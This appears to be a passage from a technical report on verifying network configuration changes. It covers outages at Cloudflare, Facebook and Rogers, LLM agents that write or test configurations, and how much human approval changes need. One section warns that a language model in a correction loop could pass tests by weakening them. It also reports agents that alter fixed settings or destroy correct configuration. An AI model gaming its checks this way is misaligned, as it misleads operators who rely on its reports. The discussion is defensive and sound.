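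Stopping the task prevented further withdrawals but did not restore the prefixes already withdrawn. Cloudflare could restore about 800 of them fairly quickly by announcing them again. For the other 300 or so, the task had also deleted the settings that connected each prefix to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to restore those settings on every machine at the edge of the network. In Tuber and Trumic's timeline, this work ended 5 hours and 7 minutes after the first withdrawals, although their text gives a total of 6 hours and 7 minutes.

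The gradual deletion left time to save three quarters of the prefixes, but they survived mainly because someone noticed. Cloudflare plans to add an automatic stop for changes that withdraw prefixes too quickly or too broadly. It also plans to keep versioned snapshots of the data its network uses, so it can restore one directly.

With BGP, traffic can fail to return to normal even after every configuration has been restored. *BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2005) gives an example with four networks.

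```
network 3 ------- network 4
    |                 |
network 2             |
    |                 |
    | backup          | primary
    |                 |
    +--- network 1 ---+
```

Network 1 buys its main connection from network 4 and a backup connection from network 2. Network 2 is a customer of network 3. Networks 3 and 4 exchange traffic as equals.

1. Normally, network 2 treats its direct route to network 1 as a last resort. It reaches network 1 through networks 3 and 4.
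2. The primary connection fails. Network 2 switches to the backup and announces that route to network 3, which passes it on to network 4. This is what network 1 wants during a failure.
3. The primary connection returns, and network 4 announces it to network 3. But network 3 prefers routes from a customer to routes from an equal, so it keeps the route through network 2. It tells network 2 nothing new, and network 2 keeps using the backup.

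Both outcomes are stable. To return to the first, network 1 has to shut down its backup session while that session is carrying traffic. In a similar example with two backup providers, it must shut down both sessions at once, even though only one of them carries traffic at any time. An operator working alone may not be able to figure this out, because the explanation depends on policies inside other companies' networks.

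A bad edit that takes down the primary session for two minutes would have the same effect as the failure in step 2. A rollback would restore the whole configuration, but traffic would still arrive over the slower or more expensive backup. Software that judges a rollback only by comparing configuration files would report success, so it also needs to compare routes and link loads with those from before the change. A twin may not give any warning either, because a calculated model like Batfish settles on one stable outcome, which could be the intended one.

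### Facebook's outage of October 2021

The outage at Facebook on 4 October 2021 combined a failed check with a loss of access. Facebook (2021) gives this account in *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage*:

1. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the capacity available on the company's backbone disconnected the whole backbone instead. The backbone links all of Facebook's data centres.
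2. An audit tool normally stops such commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through.
3. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into addresses, were in smaller facilities and still worked. They had instructions to withdraw their BGP routes if they couldn't reach the data centres, because this usually means that a facility has a bad connection. Now they all withdrew their routes, and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook.
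4. Engineers could not reach the data centres through the normal network or through the separate one for emergencies. Many of their internal tools also needed DNS and stopped working.
5. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres. Getting in took time, and the routers are hard to modify even for someone standing next to them, because the company protects them against intruders.

The rule in step 3 works when one facility loses its connection, because withdrawing that facility's routes sends users to another that works. It fails when every facility withdraws its routes at once, since users then have no facility left to reach. An operator could guard against this by limiting how many facilities may withdraw automatically at the same time.

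After restoring the backbone, Facebook increased the load gradually. Individual data centres had reported drops in power use of tens of megawatts, and bringing all the traffic back at once could have overloaded electrical systems and caches. Facebook drew on regular exercises in which it switches off a service, a data centre or a whole region, but it had never practised losing the entire backbone.

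Facebook promised stronger testing and more drills, including ways to simulate the loss of the backbone, but named no specific fix to the audit tool. It also decided to keep its strict physical security and accept slower recovery from rare outages. That trade-off is easier to defend if the emergency network is independent of the main one. In Facebook's case both networks were down, and the Canadian operator Rogers also lost access to its equipment during its 2022 outage.

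### Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Cloudflare released software in stages, but it sent configuration changes to the whole network within seconds. This contributed to two large outages less than three weeks apart.

The first began with a change to database permissions. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare (2025) explains that the change made a query return duplicate rows. Software ran this query every five minutes to build a file that helps Cloudflare recognise automated visitors. The proxy limited this file to 200 entries, and it normally has about 60. The duplicates pushed the file over the limit, and the proxy failed.

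Cloudflare had applied the database change gradually, but this made the diagnosis harder. Only some of the database servers had the change at first, so each new file could be good or bad depending on where the query ran. The network failed, recovered and failed again, and engineers suspected an attack. Staging the database change gave little protection because each resulting file went to the whole network at once.

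On 5 December, Cloudflare was rolling out a change in stages to protect customers against a security hole in React, a software library for building websites. An internal testing tool didn't support the new setting, so engineers turned the tool off with a second change, using the system that updates every server within seconds. They followed the standard procedure for disabling a rule quickly, but nobody had ever used it on this type of rule. Using it here triggered an old bug, and websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes. Emergency procedures need testing too, because engineers tend to use them when they have little time to think.

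Cloudflare's own timelines show how time was spent during these two outages and the two incidents of early 2026. All figures are minutes from the start of the harm.

| Incident | First detection or response | Cause stopped or reversed | Service restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | 3 | 176 | 182 for most traffic, 338 for all |
| 5 December 2025 | 3 | 24 | 25 |
| 22 January 2026, Miami | 15 | 25 | 25 |
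| 20 February 2026 | 17 | 50 | 307 |

In both 2025 outages, automatic monitoring detected a problem within 3 minutes, and people spent most of the remaining time finding the cause and reversing it. A staged rollout shortens that search because, if errors appear only on the servers that have just received a change, software can reverse the change before anyone knows why it failed.

The December outage affected 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes, equivalent to losing all of it for 7 minutes. If the change had gone to a representative 1% of servers first, and software had reversed it one minute after the alert, the loss would have been equivalent to less than one second of all traffic. This assumes the alert would have come just as quickly with so few servers affected, which is plausible for a fault that made nearly every request from the affected websites fail.

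In 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had completed the work that would have prevented both outages. The main remedies are:

- A system called Snapstone packages configuration changes and releases them in stages, with health measurements and automatic rollback. It can handle data files like the one in November and switches like the one in December.
- If a program can't read a new configuration, it keeps using the last one that worked. If that isn't available either, each service has a planned response, which may be to let traffic through with reduced functions.
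- Engineers have backup ways to log in to 18 important services. During the outages, Cloudflare's own security systems had kept some staff from the tools they needed, and some of those systems were also down.
- More than 200 people practised using the emergency access in a drill on 7 April 2026.

These remedies match the causes well, but the evidence that they work comes from Cloudflare itself. The company says internal configuration changes go out in stages "in most cases", so some can presumably still reach the whole network at once.

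There is a good argument for keeping a fast route, since both 2025 outages started with systems that Cloudflare updates quickly to stay ahead of attackers. But even an urgent change can have a short first stage. Five minutes on a few servers would have been long enough to trigger the December alert, and the change that caused that outage only turned off an internal testing tool.

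## Checking changes written or tested by AI systems

A language model can produce the new line for router B in seconds. A verifier checks the line the same way whoever wrote it, because it uses only the configurations. But some systems also use a language model to write the tests or run the verifier, and a mistake in either task can weaken the check.

### Three roles for a language model

A language model can have any of three roles in a change, and its mistakes do different harm in each.

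- Writing the configuration: a mistake produces a faulty change, which a good check can still catch.
- Writing the tests: a mistake leaves out a test or makes it too weak, so a faulty change can pass even though the verifier works perfectly.
- Running the verifier and reading its results: a mistake, such as entering the wrong source router, can block a correct change or let a faulty one through.

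Even in the last role, a program such as Batfish still does the verifying by calculating where packets go. The language model only chooses the query and interprets the answer.

None of these roles requires access to a live router. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates proposing a change from executing it. In its design, language models interpret requests, gather evidence and draft changes, while verifiers, controllers and authorisation rules outside the model control what reaches the network.

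### Sending errors back for correction

In a correction loop, software returns the verifier's errors to the language model, which writes a new version of the configuration for the verifier to check. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes a loop in which the verifier starts a test network, applies the configuration and returns a pass or fail with a report. An agent, a program in which a language model chooses each action and sees its result, then adds requirements to the next prompt. If an interface is missing, for example, the agent adds an instruction to attach it. If a session between two routers fails, it adds a neighbour definition with the required settings. The loop ends when every check passes.

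For the original example network, in which site E connects only to A, a loop might go like this:

| Round | Proposed change | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B announces the summary 10.1.0.0/16 | B drops packets for 10.1.5.9, which A would deliver |
| 2 | The same, plus a static route on B that sends 10.1.0.0/17 to C | Some packets for 10.1.5.9 loop between B and C |
| 3 | B announces only site F's prefix, 10.1.128.0/17 | No violations |

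The second proposal removes the reported error but creates a new one. C sends half of E's flows to B, B sends them back, and C's hash maps them to B again. The software therefore has to repeat all the checks in every round, including those that passed before.

The third proposal delivers every packet and uses both of C's links, although B's policy has to change to allow the more specific route. C now sends all traffic for F through B and all traffic for E through A. If F receives most of the traffic, the load is still badly unbalanced, and a forwarding check can't detect that.

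A loop also needs a limit, because repeated rounds don't fix every error. *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca, 2025) describes a loop that stops when the verifier approves the configuration or the number of rounds reaches a maximum. The loop uses an adapted version of Zephyr-7B, a language model small enough for operators to run on their own computers, so that configurations don't have to go to an outside company.

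### What a syntax checker can correct

Lin, Zhou and Yu (2025), in *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control*, measured the effect of a loop with GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. They asked network operators to describe in their own words common tasks for a data centre network with four switches. GPT-4o attempted 13 of these requests three times each.

Their verifier is a syntax checker that compares each output with a YANG schema, a formal description of a device's settings and their allowed values. In one example, GPT-4o assigns an address to a port without first listing the port as an interface. The checker reports the broken rule, the agent looks up the relevant part of the schema, and GPT-4o adds an interface entry.

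Without the verifier, 33% of the outputs had valid syntax. The verifier's feedback corrected 87.5% of the errors within five rounds, and 77% of the verified outputs could be deployed without error. The 77% matches 30 of all 39 outputs, so it probably counts any that never passed the verifier as failures.

Most of the remaining errors were ones a syntax checker can't detect: inconsistent addresses or network numbers, devices with no configuration, and access lists without the necessary "deny" rules. The 77% figure is based on human experts' judgment of whether each output was correct, not on a proof about routing.

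Information about the network mattered as much as the verifier did:

| What GPT-4o received | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Verifier feedback, but no information about the network | 0% |
| A description of the network in words, but no verifier feedback | 33% |
| Raw configuration files and verifier feedback | 46% |
| A description in words and verifier feedback | 77% |

These percentages are rough because they come from only 13 requests on one small network. The 0% is still easy to believe, because syntax corrections give a language model no information about which addresses are already in use.

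### NetConfArena

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and newer test that lets agents work on running networks. Its 96 task templates, built from vendor manuals, tutorials and practice labs, cover routing, tunnels and private networks, and 41 are about BGP. Each template has five versions with different addresses, names and settings, so that agents can't just repeat memorised configurations.

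Each task runs on small emulated networks with vendors' router software. An agent has 20 turns to read configurations, apply commands, run diagnostics such as ping, wait for routes to settle, and submit its work. Hidden tests then check the network's behaviour, and the agent passes only if every test succeeds.

The researchers ran four language models on 480 tasks, once with "thinking" off and once with it on, for a total of 3,840 runs. Thinking is an option that makes a model write out its reasoning before it acts.

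| Language model | Tasks passed, thinking off | Tasks passed, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.3% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.6% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.2% | 73.8% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse with thinking on, partly because it sometimes sent several actions in one turn. The interface accepts only one action per turn, and after the error message the agent submitted without having configured anything. This happened in 7.9% of its runs. Better software around the model could probably prevent it, for example by rejecting submissions that contain no changes.

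Liu and colleagues found four main kinds of failure:

- The agent lacks knowledge of a protocol or command. When one task called for a summary route in RIP, an older routing protocol, an agent used static discard routes and redistribution as it might for BGP or OSPF.
- It keeps checking the network without fixing what the checks reveal, until it runs out of turns.
- It gives up after an unexpected message.
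- It changes something the task fixed in advance. One agent replaced the given link addresses with its own addressing plan, which was consistent but wrong.

A verifier can easily catch the last kind if somebody has specified that the addresses must not change. NetConfArena's tests check for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly forbids them, so an agent can pass while leaking routes to a neighbour or breaking a connection outside the task. The 85.2% may therefore include changes that an operator would reject.

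### Larger networks and other language models

Repairing a large network seems much harder. In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) created 231 faulty networks with 20 to 754 devices and up to eight faults at once. They used Batfish to list what each healthy network did, such as which routers could reach which prefixes, and then checked whether a proposed repair restored all of this behavior without breaking anything else. The best of nine language models fully repaired 25% of the networks. Many repairs were partial or caused new violations, and performance fell as the networks grew.

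This is a stricter test than NetConfArena's because it also counts damage to behaviour that worked before. Protogeros and colleagues conclude that language models need to work in a loop with formal verification, and their results support including a before-and-after comparison in that loop.

*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) tested four language-model agents. The agents could solve basic tasks, but on expert-level ones they got stuck repeating commands that had no effect, or destroyed correct parts of the configuration.

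Part of the score in NetAgentBench depends on whether the agent's commands still work when run a second time. Suppose an agent turns off OSPF on all of a router's interfaces and then turns it back on for one. The first run causes no trouble on an unconfigured router, but the second briefly interrupts OSPF on the interface already in use, and the router may lose its neighbour. The configuration is the same after both runs, so a check of the final configuration would miss the interruption.

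Stronger language models have come out since these tests, so current models may have higher success rates. An operator should test the model it plans to use, using changes from its own network.

### How Aether tests a change

Aether, the system that Auge and colleagues built at Cisco and Swisscom, uses language models to write and run the tests. It doesn't write the change. Five agents, all based on GPT-4o, divide the work. An Assistant talks to the engineer and passes tasks to the other four:

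1. The Impact Assessment agent reads the change request and lists the devices and services it could affect.
2. The Test Planner uses this list and the current state of the network to write tests for the change.
3. An engineer or other software writes the configuration, and Aether creates a candidate snapshot from it.
4. The Test Executor chooses a tool for each test, runs it and reports the results.
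5. A Query agent looks up details for the others, such as a router's addresses.

If the tests fail, the engineer can revise the change and run them again. A person makes the final decision to deploy.

The twin stores the network as a graph with separate layers, including devices, interfaces, routes and access lists. The Query agent translates questions in English into database queries on this graph, because the configurations of a whole network are too long for a language model to read at once. The twin also keeps a hash of every layer on every device, so when another change lands first, Aether can identify which layers conflict and repeat only the tests that depend on them.

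For testing, the agents can use Batfish to check reachability, loops and access lists or to compare two snapshots. They can use ns-3 or RouteNet to estimate delay and loss, and Diffy to look for unusual configuration patterns. Aether doesn't yet include an emulator, so it can miss faults in the vendors' software.

### Eight invented changes and two real incidents

Auge and colleagues first tested Aether on eight invented changes. A network expert, with help from generative AI, prepared one correct and one faulty version of each. The researchers had a language model reword each request three times and ran every combination ten times.

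Aether counts a change as blocked if at least one test fails. Precision is the share of blocked changes that really are faulty:

precision = faulty changes blocked / all changes blocked

| Change | Problem in the faulty version | Faulty versions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router maintenance | Backup path doesn't work | 60% | 0.67 |
| Firewall update | Violates a policy | 90% | 0.56 |
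| Rewritten access list | Behaves differently from the old one | 100% | 0.62 |
| Maximum packet size | Devices disagree | 100% | 0.62 |
| Moving a virtual local network | Devices not coordinated | 100% | 0.56 |
| Moving a link to an internet provider | Performance target missed | 100% | 0.69 |
| Sharing routes between IS-IS domains | Routing loop | 100% | 0.56 |
| Route summary | Blackhole | 100% | 0.83 |
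| Average | | 94% | 0.64 |

The weakest result is for the backup path. Tests of normal traffic don't use a backup path, so the Test Planner has to include the failure that would bring it into use. An operator with redundant links would do better to run the failure checks on every change than to rely on a language model to plan them.

Many false alarms came from tests that needed data the twin lacked or didn't fully support. Counting only the test aimed at the main problem raises Aether's precision to 0.89. However, the researchers knew the main problem in advance, and an engineer checking a new change usually won't.

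They then recreated two past incidents from an internet provider's network in a laboratory copy with 25 routers and more than 30,000 lines of configuration. The copy kept the real network's design but had fewer devices.

The first incident was a loop between two IS-IS domains that passed routes back and forth. The second closely resembles the fault in the example network. Engineers configured an existing summary on a new aggregation router that lacked some of the routes that the summary covered, and the router dropped half the flows.

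| | IS-IS loop | Summary blackhole |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty versions blocked | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 57% | 90% |
| Tests required by experts that an average run included | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| Time per run | 414 seconds | 395 seconds |

The abstract reports 100% error detection but omits that this figure covers only the two incidents. The average for the eight invented changes is 94%. Repeated runs show that Aether finds these two faults reliably, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle other faults.

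Some runs also left out a required test. The plan for the IS-IS incident lacked an end-to-end connectivity test in 25% of runs. In 11% of runs, the plan for the summary lacked a test to check that certain routes stay hidden from other routers. Other tests in the plan still caught the faults, but the missing test might be the only one that would catch a different fault.

The language model also made mistakes when running the tools. The Test Executor sometimes entered the wrong parameters, and in the incidents most false alarms came from the Query agent writing a bad database query or misreading the result. Tests that used a dedicated tool such as Batfish were much more reliable, so an operator can probably reduce false alarms by replacing free-form queries with fixed ones. Auge and colleagues report full results only for GPT-4o. A newer language model might write better queries but would still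 lack any data missing from the twin.

### What these rates mean for 1,000 changes

Aether's precision of 0.64 means that about a third of its alarms were false on a test set in which half the changes were faulty. That share would be different for an operator with a different proportion of faulty changes. The following figures are calculated from the published averages, not measured.

In the test set, Aether blocked 94 of every 100 faulty changes. Its precision was 0.64, so for every 100 faulty and 100 correct changes, it must have blocked about 147 (94 / 0.64), including 53 correct ones. Its false alarm rate, the share of correct changes wrongly blocked, is therefore about 53%. The rate for each of the eight changes ranges from 20% for the route summary to 79% for the virtual local network and the IS-IS loop.

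Suppose an operator makes 1,000 changes, of which 2% are faulty. The table also shows a case where 15% are faulty, which is close to DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate in NetConfArena.

| Out of 1,000 changes | 2% faulty | 15% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes blocked | 19 | 141 |
| Faulty changes passed | 1 | 9 |
| Correct changes blocked | 518 | 449 |
| Correct changes passed | 462 | 401 |
| Share of blocked changes that are faulty | 3.5% | 24% |
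| Share of passed changes that are faulty | 0.3% | 2.2% |

If 2% of changes are faulty, an engineer would investigate about 28 false alarms for every real fault found. People tend to stop taking such alarms seriously, which makes the 94% detection rate much less useful. A pass is more informative, because it lowers the chance that a change is faulty from 2% to 0.3%.

When 15% of changes are faulty, those that pass the check contain slightly more faults than the other operator's changes did before any check. An operator that lets a language model write its changes may therefore need a much better check to stay as safe as before. Deciding which changes need a person's approval includes deciding how much of that work a human reviewer should do.

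Real rates could be quite different. The eight changes were chosen to cover difficult problems, and routine changes might cause fewer false alarms. The second column also assumes that Aether would catch a language model's mistakes as often as it caught those in its test set.

### When the author and the tester share a mistake

That assumption is doubtful if the same language model writes both the change and its tests. Suppose it wrongly believes that a router can reach every address in any summary it announces. Asked to make C share the load, it adds the summary on B and writes three tests:

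- C has two next hops for 10.1.0.0/16.
- Packets from C can reach site E.
- Packets from C can reach site F.

All three tests pass, and the verifier's answers are correct, but B still drops half of C's flows to E. A test for that would find the fault, but nothing prompts the language model to write one, because it works from the assumption that B can reach E. The tests also produce no errors that could be sent back for correction.

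A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. If 10% of changes are faulty and independently written tests miss 10% of the faults, 1% of all changes are faulty and still pass. If half of the faults come from a misunderstanding that the tests share, all of those pass, and the share of changes that are faulty and still pass rises to 5.5%.

NetConfArena's final tests are hidden and separate from those the agent runs, so the results give some idea of how unreliable an agent's own checks can be. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B submitted its work in 53% of runs, and 71% of those submissions failed the hidden tests. With thinking also off, only 4% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's submissions failed. Some failures happened because the agent gave up, so they don't all come from poor self-checking.

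Liu and colleagues faced the same problem when they built NetConfArena, since they used a language model to draft the hidden tests. Human reviewers read the drafts, and software ran each test on an emulated network with a reference configuration. This second step finds tests that expect the wrong behaviour from a router, but it can't detect missing tests.

Aether is better protected than a system that both writes and tests changes, because its agents don't write the change. But the Test Planner works from the Impact Assessment agent's list, so a router missing from that list may also be missing from the tests. Aether would lose much of its protection if an engineer also used GPT-4o to write the change.

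A second language model may help, but it could have learned the same misconception from the same manuals and forums. Checks that don't depend on a language model's understanding are safer. In the example, a multipath consistency check would expose the blackhole even if everyone involved had misunderstood summaries, and a comparison with the old snapshot would show that packets from F no longer reach E through B. The operator should also finalize the tests before the correction loop starts and keep them where the language model can't edit them, so that it can't pass a test by weakening it.

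## Deciding which changes need a person's approval

A verifier can look for errors more thoroughly than a change advisory board can, but that is only part of what an approver does.

### What an approver does

| Job | Can a check before deployment do it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Find errors | Yes, often better than a person | The specification is complete and the twin is accurate for this class of change |
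| Confirm the intent | Only by comparing the result with a written specification | Someone who knows the purpose has approved the specification |
| Judge the risk and timing | Partly | The possible harm is limited and reversible |
| Authorise the change | It can enforce a permission but not grant one | The request comes from someone with authority over the service |
| Answer for the result | No | A named person is responsible for the class of change |

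Finding errors is the easiest job to hand over to a verifier, which checks every address in seconds. A reviewer would have to keep C's hash, both summaries and B's discard route in mind at once to find the blackhole in the example network by reading.

Confirming the intent is harder. A verifier can prove that C will use both links, but its inputs don't include the operator's plan to remove router B next month. Someone who knows the reason for the change has to check the specification against it. For routine requests, such as a customer ordering access to one more port, a web form can serve as the specification, and a person needs to approve the form once, not every request.

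Software can do much of the judging of risk and timing. It can count the customers behind the affected routers, calculate spare capacity and delay a change while another is in progress. But it can't account for events that aren't in its data, so if a hospital at site F is moving its patient records tonight, someone has to enter that in a calendar the software checks. Automating this judgement is also safe only if the operator can undo any harm a change causes, and restoring an old configuration doesn't always restore service.

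Many organisations already keep a list of "standard changes", routine types that the change board approves once and engineers then make without a meeting. Automatic approval of AI-written changes would mostly extend that list.

A program cannot be held accountable for the result of a change it approves. If an automatically approved change cuts off emergency calls, the regulator will expect a person to explain why. That person could be the owner of that class of change, who is responsible for the rule that allowed it, provided the owner can also suspend the rule.

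### Forward's case for deployment without people

Forward Networks sells a calculated model based on header space analysis. In May 2026 it announced Forward Predict, which applies that model to proposed changes. According to the company's *Forward Launches Forward Predict to Unlock Autonomous Networking* (2026), the product's certainty lets AI agents "propose, verify, and deploy at machine speed without human intervention". Forward Predict was then in beta testing with selected customers.

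A proof about every possible packet is stronger evidence than a reviewer's impression, and reviewers can't keep up with software that designs many changes at once. In *Today Your Network Can See Its Future*, Forward's chief executive, Erickson (2026), compares the company's product to a compiler. A language model that writes code can compile it, run the tests and correct its mistakes, and Forward wants to give network agents a similar way to check their work.

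An interviewer in TechRadar's *Every other industry running mission critical infrastructure solved this problem years ago* put a stronger claim to co-founder Nikhil Handigol, that Forward proposes to prevent 100% of outages caused by configuration errors, and asked whether any strings were attached. Handigol answered that there were none, and then explained what the claim rests on:

- The model includes the configuration and operational state of every device in the network.
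- Its inputs are accurate and current. Forward collects data regularly, and the customer can take a fresh snapshot just before deployment.
- The model matches real equipment. Forward's engineers compare it with test hardware from every supported vendor.

Erickson's description of the process adds a fourth condition, that the user defines the intent and the tests that the software applies.

These conditions are hard to meet. Developers of other verifiers found many errors in models they had maintained for years, and bad data caused most of Hoyan's wrong predictions. Handigol also says that the product currently proves the outcome of changes to connectivity and security, and that broader impact analysis comes next. The proof could therefore miss a configuration error that overloads a link. Neither the interview nor the press release gives a measured rate of missed faults, so the 100% is best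 read as the result expected if every condition is true.

Forward's descriptions of the workflow are more cautious than the press release. Erickson keeps human approval as a separate stage between testing and deployment. In *Forward Predict is now generally available*, Kalra (2026) expects change advisory boards to continue but to base their decisions on verified evidence. Kalra also describes a "controlled progression" from human-in-the-loop operation, in which a person approves each action, to human-on-the-loop operation, in which a person supervises and can step in.

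In *Why a network digital twin is the missing piece for AI-era operations*, the industry analyst Kerravala (2026) notes that Forward has an obvious stake in concluding that autonomous networks need a twin like its own, but says network leaders constantly raise the underlying problem with him. He isn't fully independent, because Forward's press release quotes him in support of the product.

The most concrete result so far comes from IG Group, a beta customer. One of its engineers told Forward that automated path checks cut the delivery time for firewall changes by roughly 95%, partly by catching requests for unnecessary rules. Kalra gives no figure for faults. Firewall rules are still a sensible place to start, since operators get many similar requests, each with a narrow purpose.

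### The case for keeping a person in charge

Auge and colleagues designed Aether so that people decide on critical deployments and accept the risk. Aether's high false alarm rate would be reason enough for this today, but people would still need to decide if the tools were better, because accepting a risk involves a choice about other people's losses that can't be made from a probability alone. A one-in-a-thousand chance of cutting off site E may be fine in an ordinary week and unacceptable on the night the site counts election results. An organisation can write rules for such choices in advance, but people will not foresee every case.

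Between these positions lies gradual delegation. In their survey of network automation, Zhang and colleagues distinguish five levels of it:

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| C0 | People choose and approve every substantive action |
| C1 | The system proposes, and a person approves each action |
| C2 | The system handles routine tasks within fixed limits and passes unusual or risky cases to people |
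| C3 | The system decides and acts more broadly without approval for each action, under explicit constraints |
| C4 | The system governs itself within a declared area, under people's general goals |

Most of the language-model systems in the survey are at C0 or C1. One exception is Confucius, a production system at C2 that carries out approved workflows, but the agent itself has no authority to commit changes. Zhang and colleagues argue that better proposals alone don't justify more authority, and warn that verification and rollback can limit risk but can't make up for poor knowledge of the network. For example, an agent with an outdated customer list could prove that its change is harmless to everyone on the list and still disrupt service for a customer who is missing from it.

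The survey suggests gathering evidence before delegating through studies in shadow mode, where a system works beside live operations without controlling them. An operator could apply this to approvals by having software record which changes it would have approved while people continue to decide. After a few hundred changes, the operator would know how often the software and the people disagreed and could investigate which decisions were right.

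Gradual delegation seems the most defensible because it treats a firewall rule differently from a change to core routing. It also fits what Forward describes in its longer texts, though not its slogan.

### What operators say they do

Operators' public statements in 2026 mostly describe where they want to go. The industry group TM Forum rates network autonomy from level 0 to level 5, and NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* puts typical network operations at level 2 or 3, where software executes predefined solutions in selected parts of the network. NVIDIA sells the hardware and software for reaching higher levels, so it has an interest in describing a gap, but *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) gives a similar account. It reports that operators are deploying agents to analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, while decisions without people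 remain a longer-term ambition.

In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), a vice-president at the French operator Orange says that agents first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within defined boundaries, and eventually coordinate work across the network. Operators have to earn trust and prove business value at each step.

When NGMN, an alliance of mobile operators, published a report on AI agents, Orange's chief technology officer, Laurent Leboucher, called for guardrails and the possibility of human intervention when necessary, according to InfoCom's *NGMN* (2026). But he also expects operators to take controlled risks as they learn. Vodafone's head of research and development, Luke Ibbetson, listed appropriate human oversight among the preconditions for safe deployment.

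TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that software developed by Verizon eliminated manual intervention from handovers between radio technologies for its fixed wireless customers. This task is much narrower than writing a new routing policy, so it is little evidence of whether Verizon would let an agent edit its core routers.

None of these statements contains a rule for which configuration changes may skip approval.

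### How well people review changes

The evidence for requiring board approval is weak. DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveyed software organisations for its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report. Respondents whose significant changes needed formal approval from an outside body, such as a board or senior manager, were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA also found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

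The first result follows partly from DORA's definition of performance, which includes speed, because waiting for a board takes time. The second result is more relevant. It doesn't prove that boards are useless, since the data are survey answers and organisations with riskier systems may be more likely to have a board. Networks also differ from most software, because one bad line of configuration can affect every service at once. But someone who wants to keep a board to find errors can't assume that it works.

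Giving reviewers a computer's verdict can also lead them to rely on it too much. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a very reliable but imperfect aid. When the aid failed to alert them to events, these participants missed more of them than people who had no aid. They also followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it.

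Experience reduces this effect but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
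| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Neither experiment involved network engineers, but an approval board that reads "all tests passed" is in a similar position to the participants. If 2% of an operator's changes are faulty, Aether's published averages imply that only about one in 400 changes that pass is faulty. Few people would stay alert through hundreds of correct changes to find it.

A person's time is therefore better spent on the specification, before there is a verdict. This corresponds to the board's first meeting, where members discuss the purpose of the change and what the tests should cover. For suitable classes of change, a verifier can replace the second meeting. When a person must approve the final change, the operator can ask them to write down the effects they expect before they see the results, so that any surprise stands out.

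### How Rogers lowered a risk rating

The Canadian operator Rogers rated changes by risk in its approval process, and on 8 July 2022 a change rated "Low" brought down its whole network. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review commissioned by Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, describes how this happened.

1. Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases. It rated the risk of the first change "High" and that of later changes "Medium".
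2. The first five phases succeeded. Rogers' risk algorithm counted earlier successes, so it lowered the rating for the sixth phase to "Low".
3. Because of the "Low" rating, staff did not have to give the change extra scrutiny, get approval from a higher level or test it in a laboratory.
4. To tidy the configuration, staff deleted a filter on the distribution routers, which connect the core to the rest of the network. Without it, those routers passed a huge number of internet routes from BGP into OSPF.
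5. The core routers had no limit on how much routing data they would accept, and they crashed within minutes.

More than 12 million customers lost service, including emergency calls, and Rogers took about 26 hours to gradually restore it. Xona Partners concludes that the change's risk rating was out of line with industry practice, which is to classify such a change as high-risk and require a laboratory test.

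The algorithm wrongly used the success of five changes as evidence about a sixth that did something different. It also lowered the whole rating because of that success, although a good record can only be evidence that a fault is unlikely. The harm from a fault in the sixth phase was as large as it would have been in the first.

A check on a twin would probably have caught the mistake. Staff were cleaning up the configuration, so the specification should have required the network's behavior to stay the same. A calculated model with the internet routes in its snapshot would have shown those routes spreading into OSPF. The change would then have failed the check, even if the model didn't include the number of routes a core router can hold. Human review didn't guarantee that the error would be caught, since Rogers' process already included audits of changes and they missed it.

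Rogers had made several changes in the same maintenance window, so during the recovery engineers weren't sure which to reverse. They began with the wrong one and took about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they couldn't reach the routers' error logs at first. Xona Partners advise operators to manage the number of changes in each window carefully. Software that approves changes by itself should allow only one at a time in any part of the network, so that it's clear which change to roll back if something fails.

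Rogers has since introduced a new risk algorithm, more laboratory tests and tools for validating router configurations.

### What a clean record proves

An operator may still want to relax approval for a class of change that has never caused trouble. How far it can do so depends on the number of changes. If each change has a probability p of causing harm, the chance that n changes in a row are all harmless is

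(1 − p)^n

The highest value of p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So pn is about 3, which gives the simple rule behind the earlier limits for replayed changes:

highest plausible harm rate ≈ 3 / n

| Harmless changes in a row | Highest plausible harm rate | Time needed at 20 changes a week |
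|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 2 days |
| 30 | 10% | 11 days |
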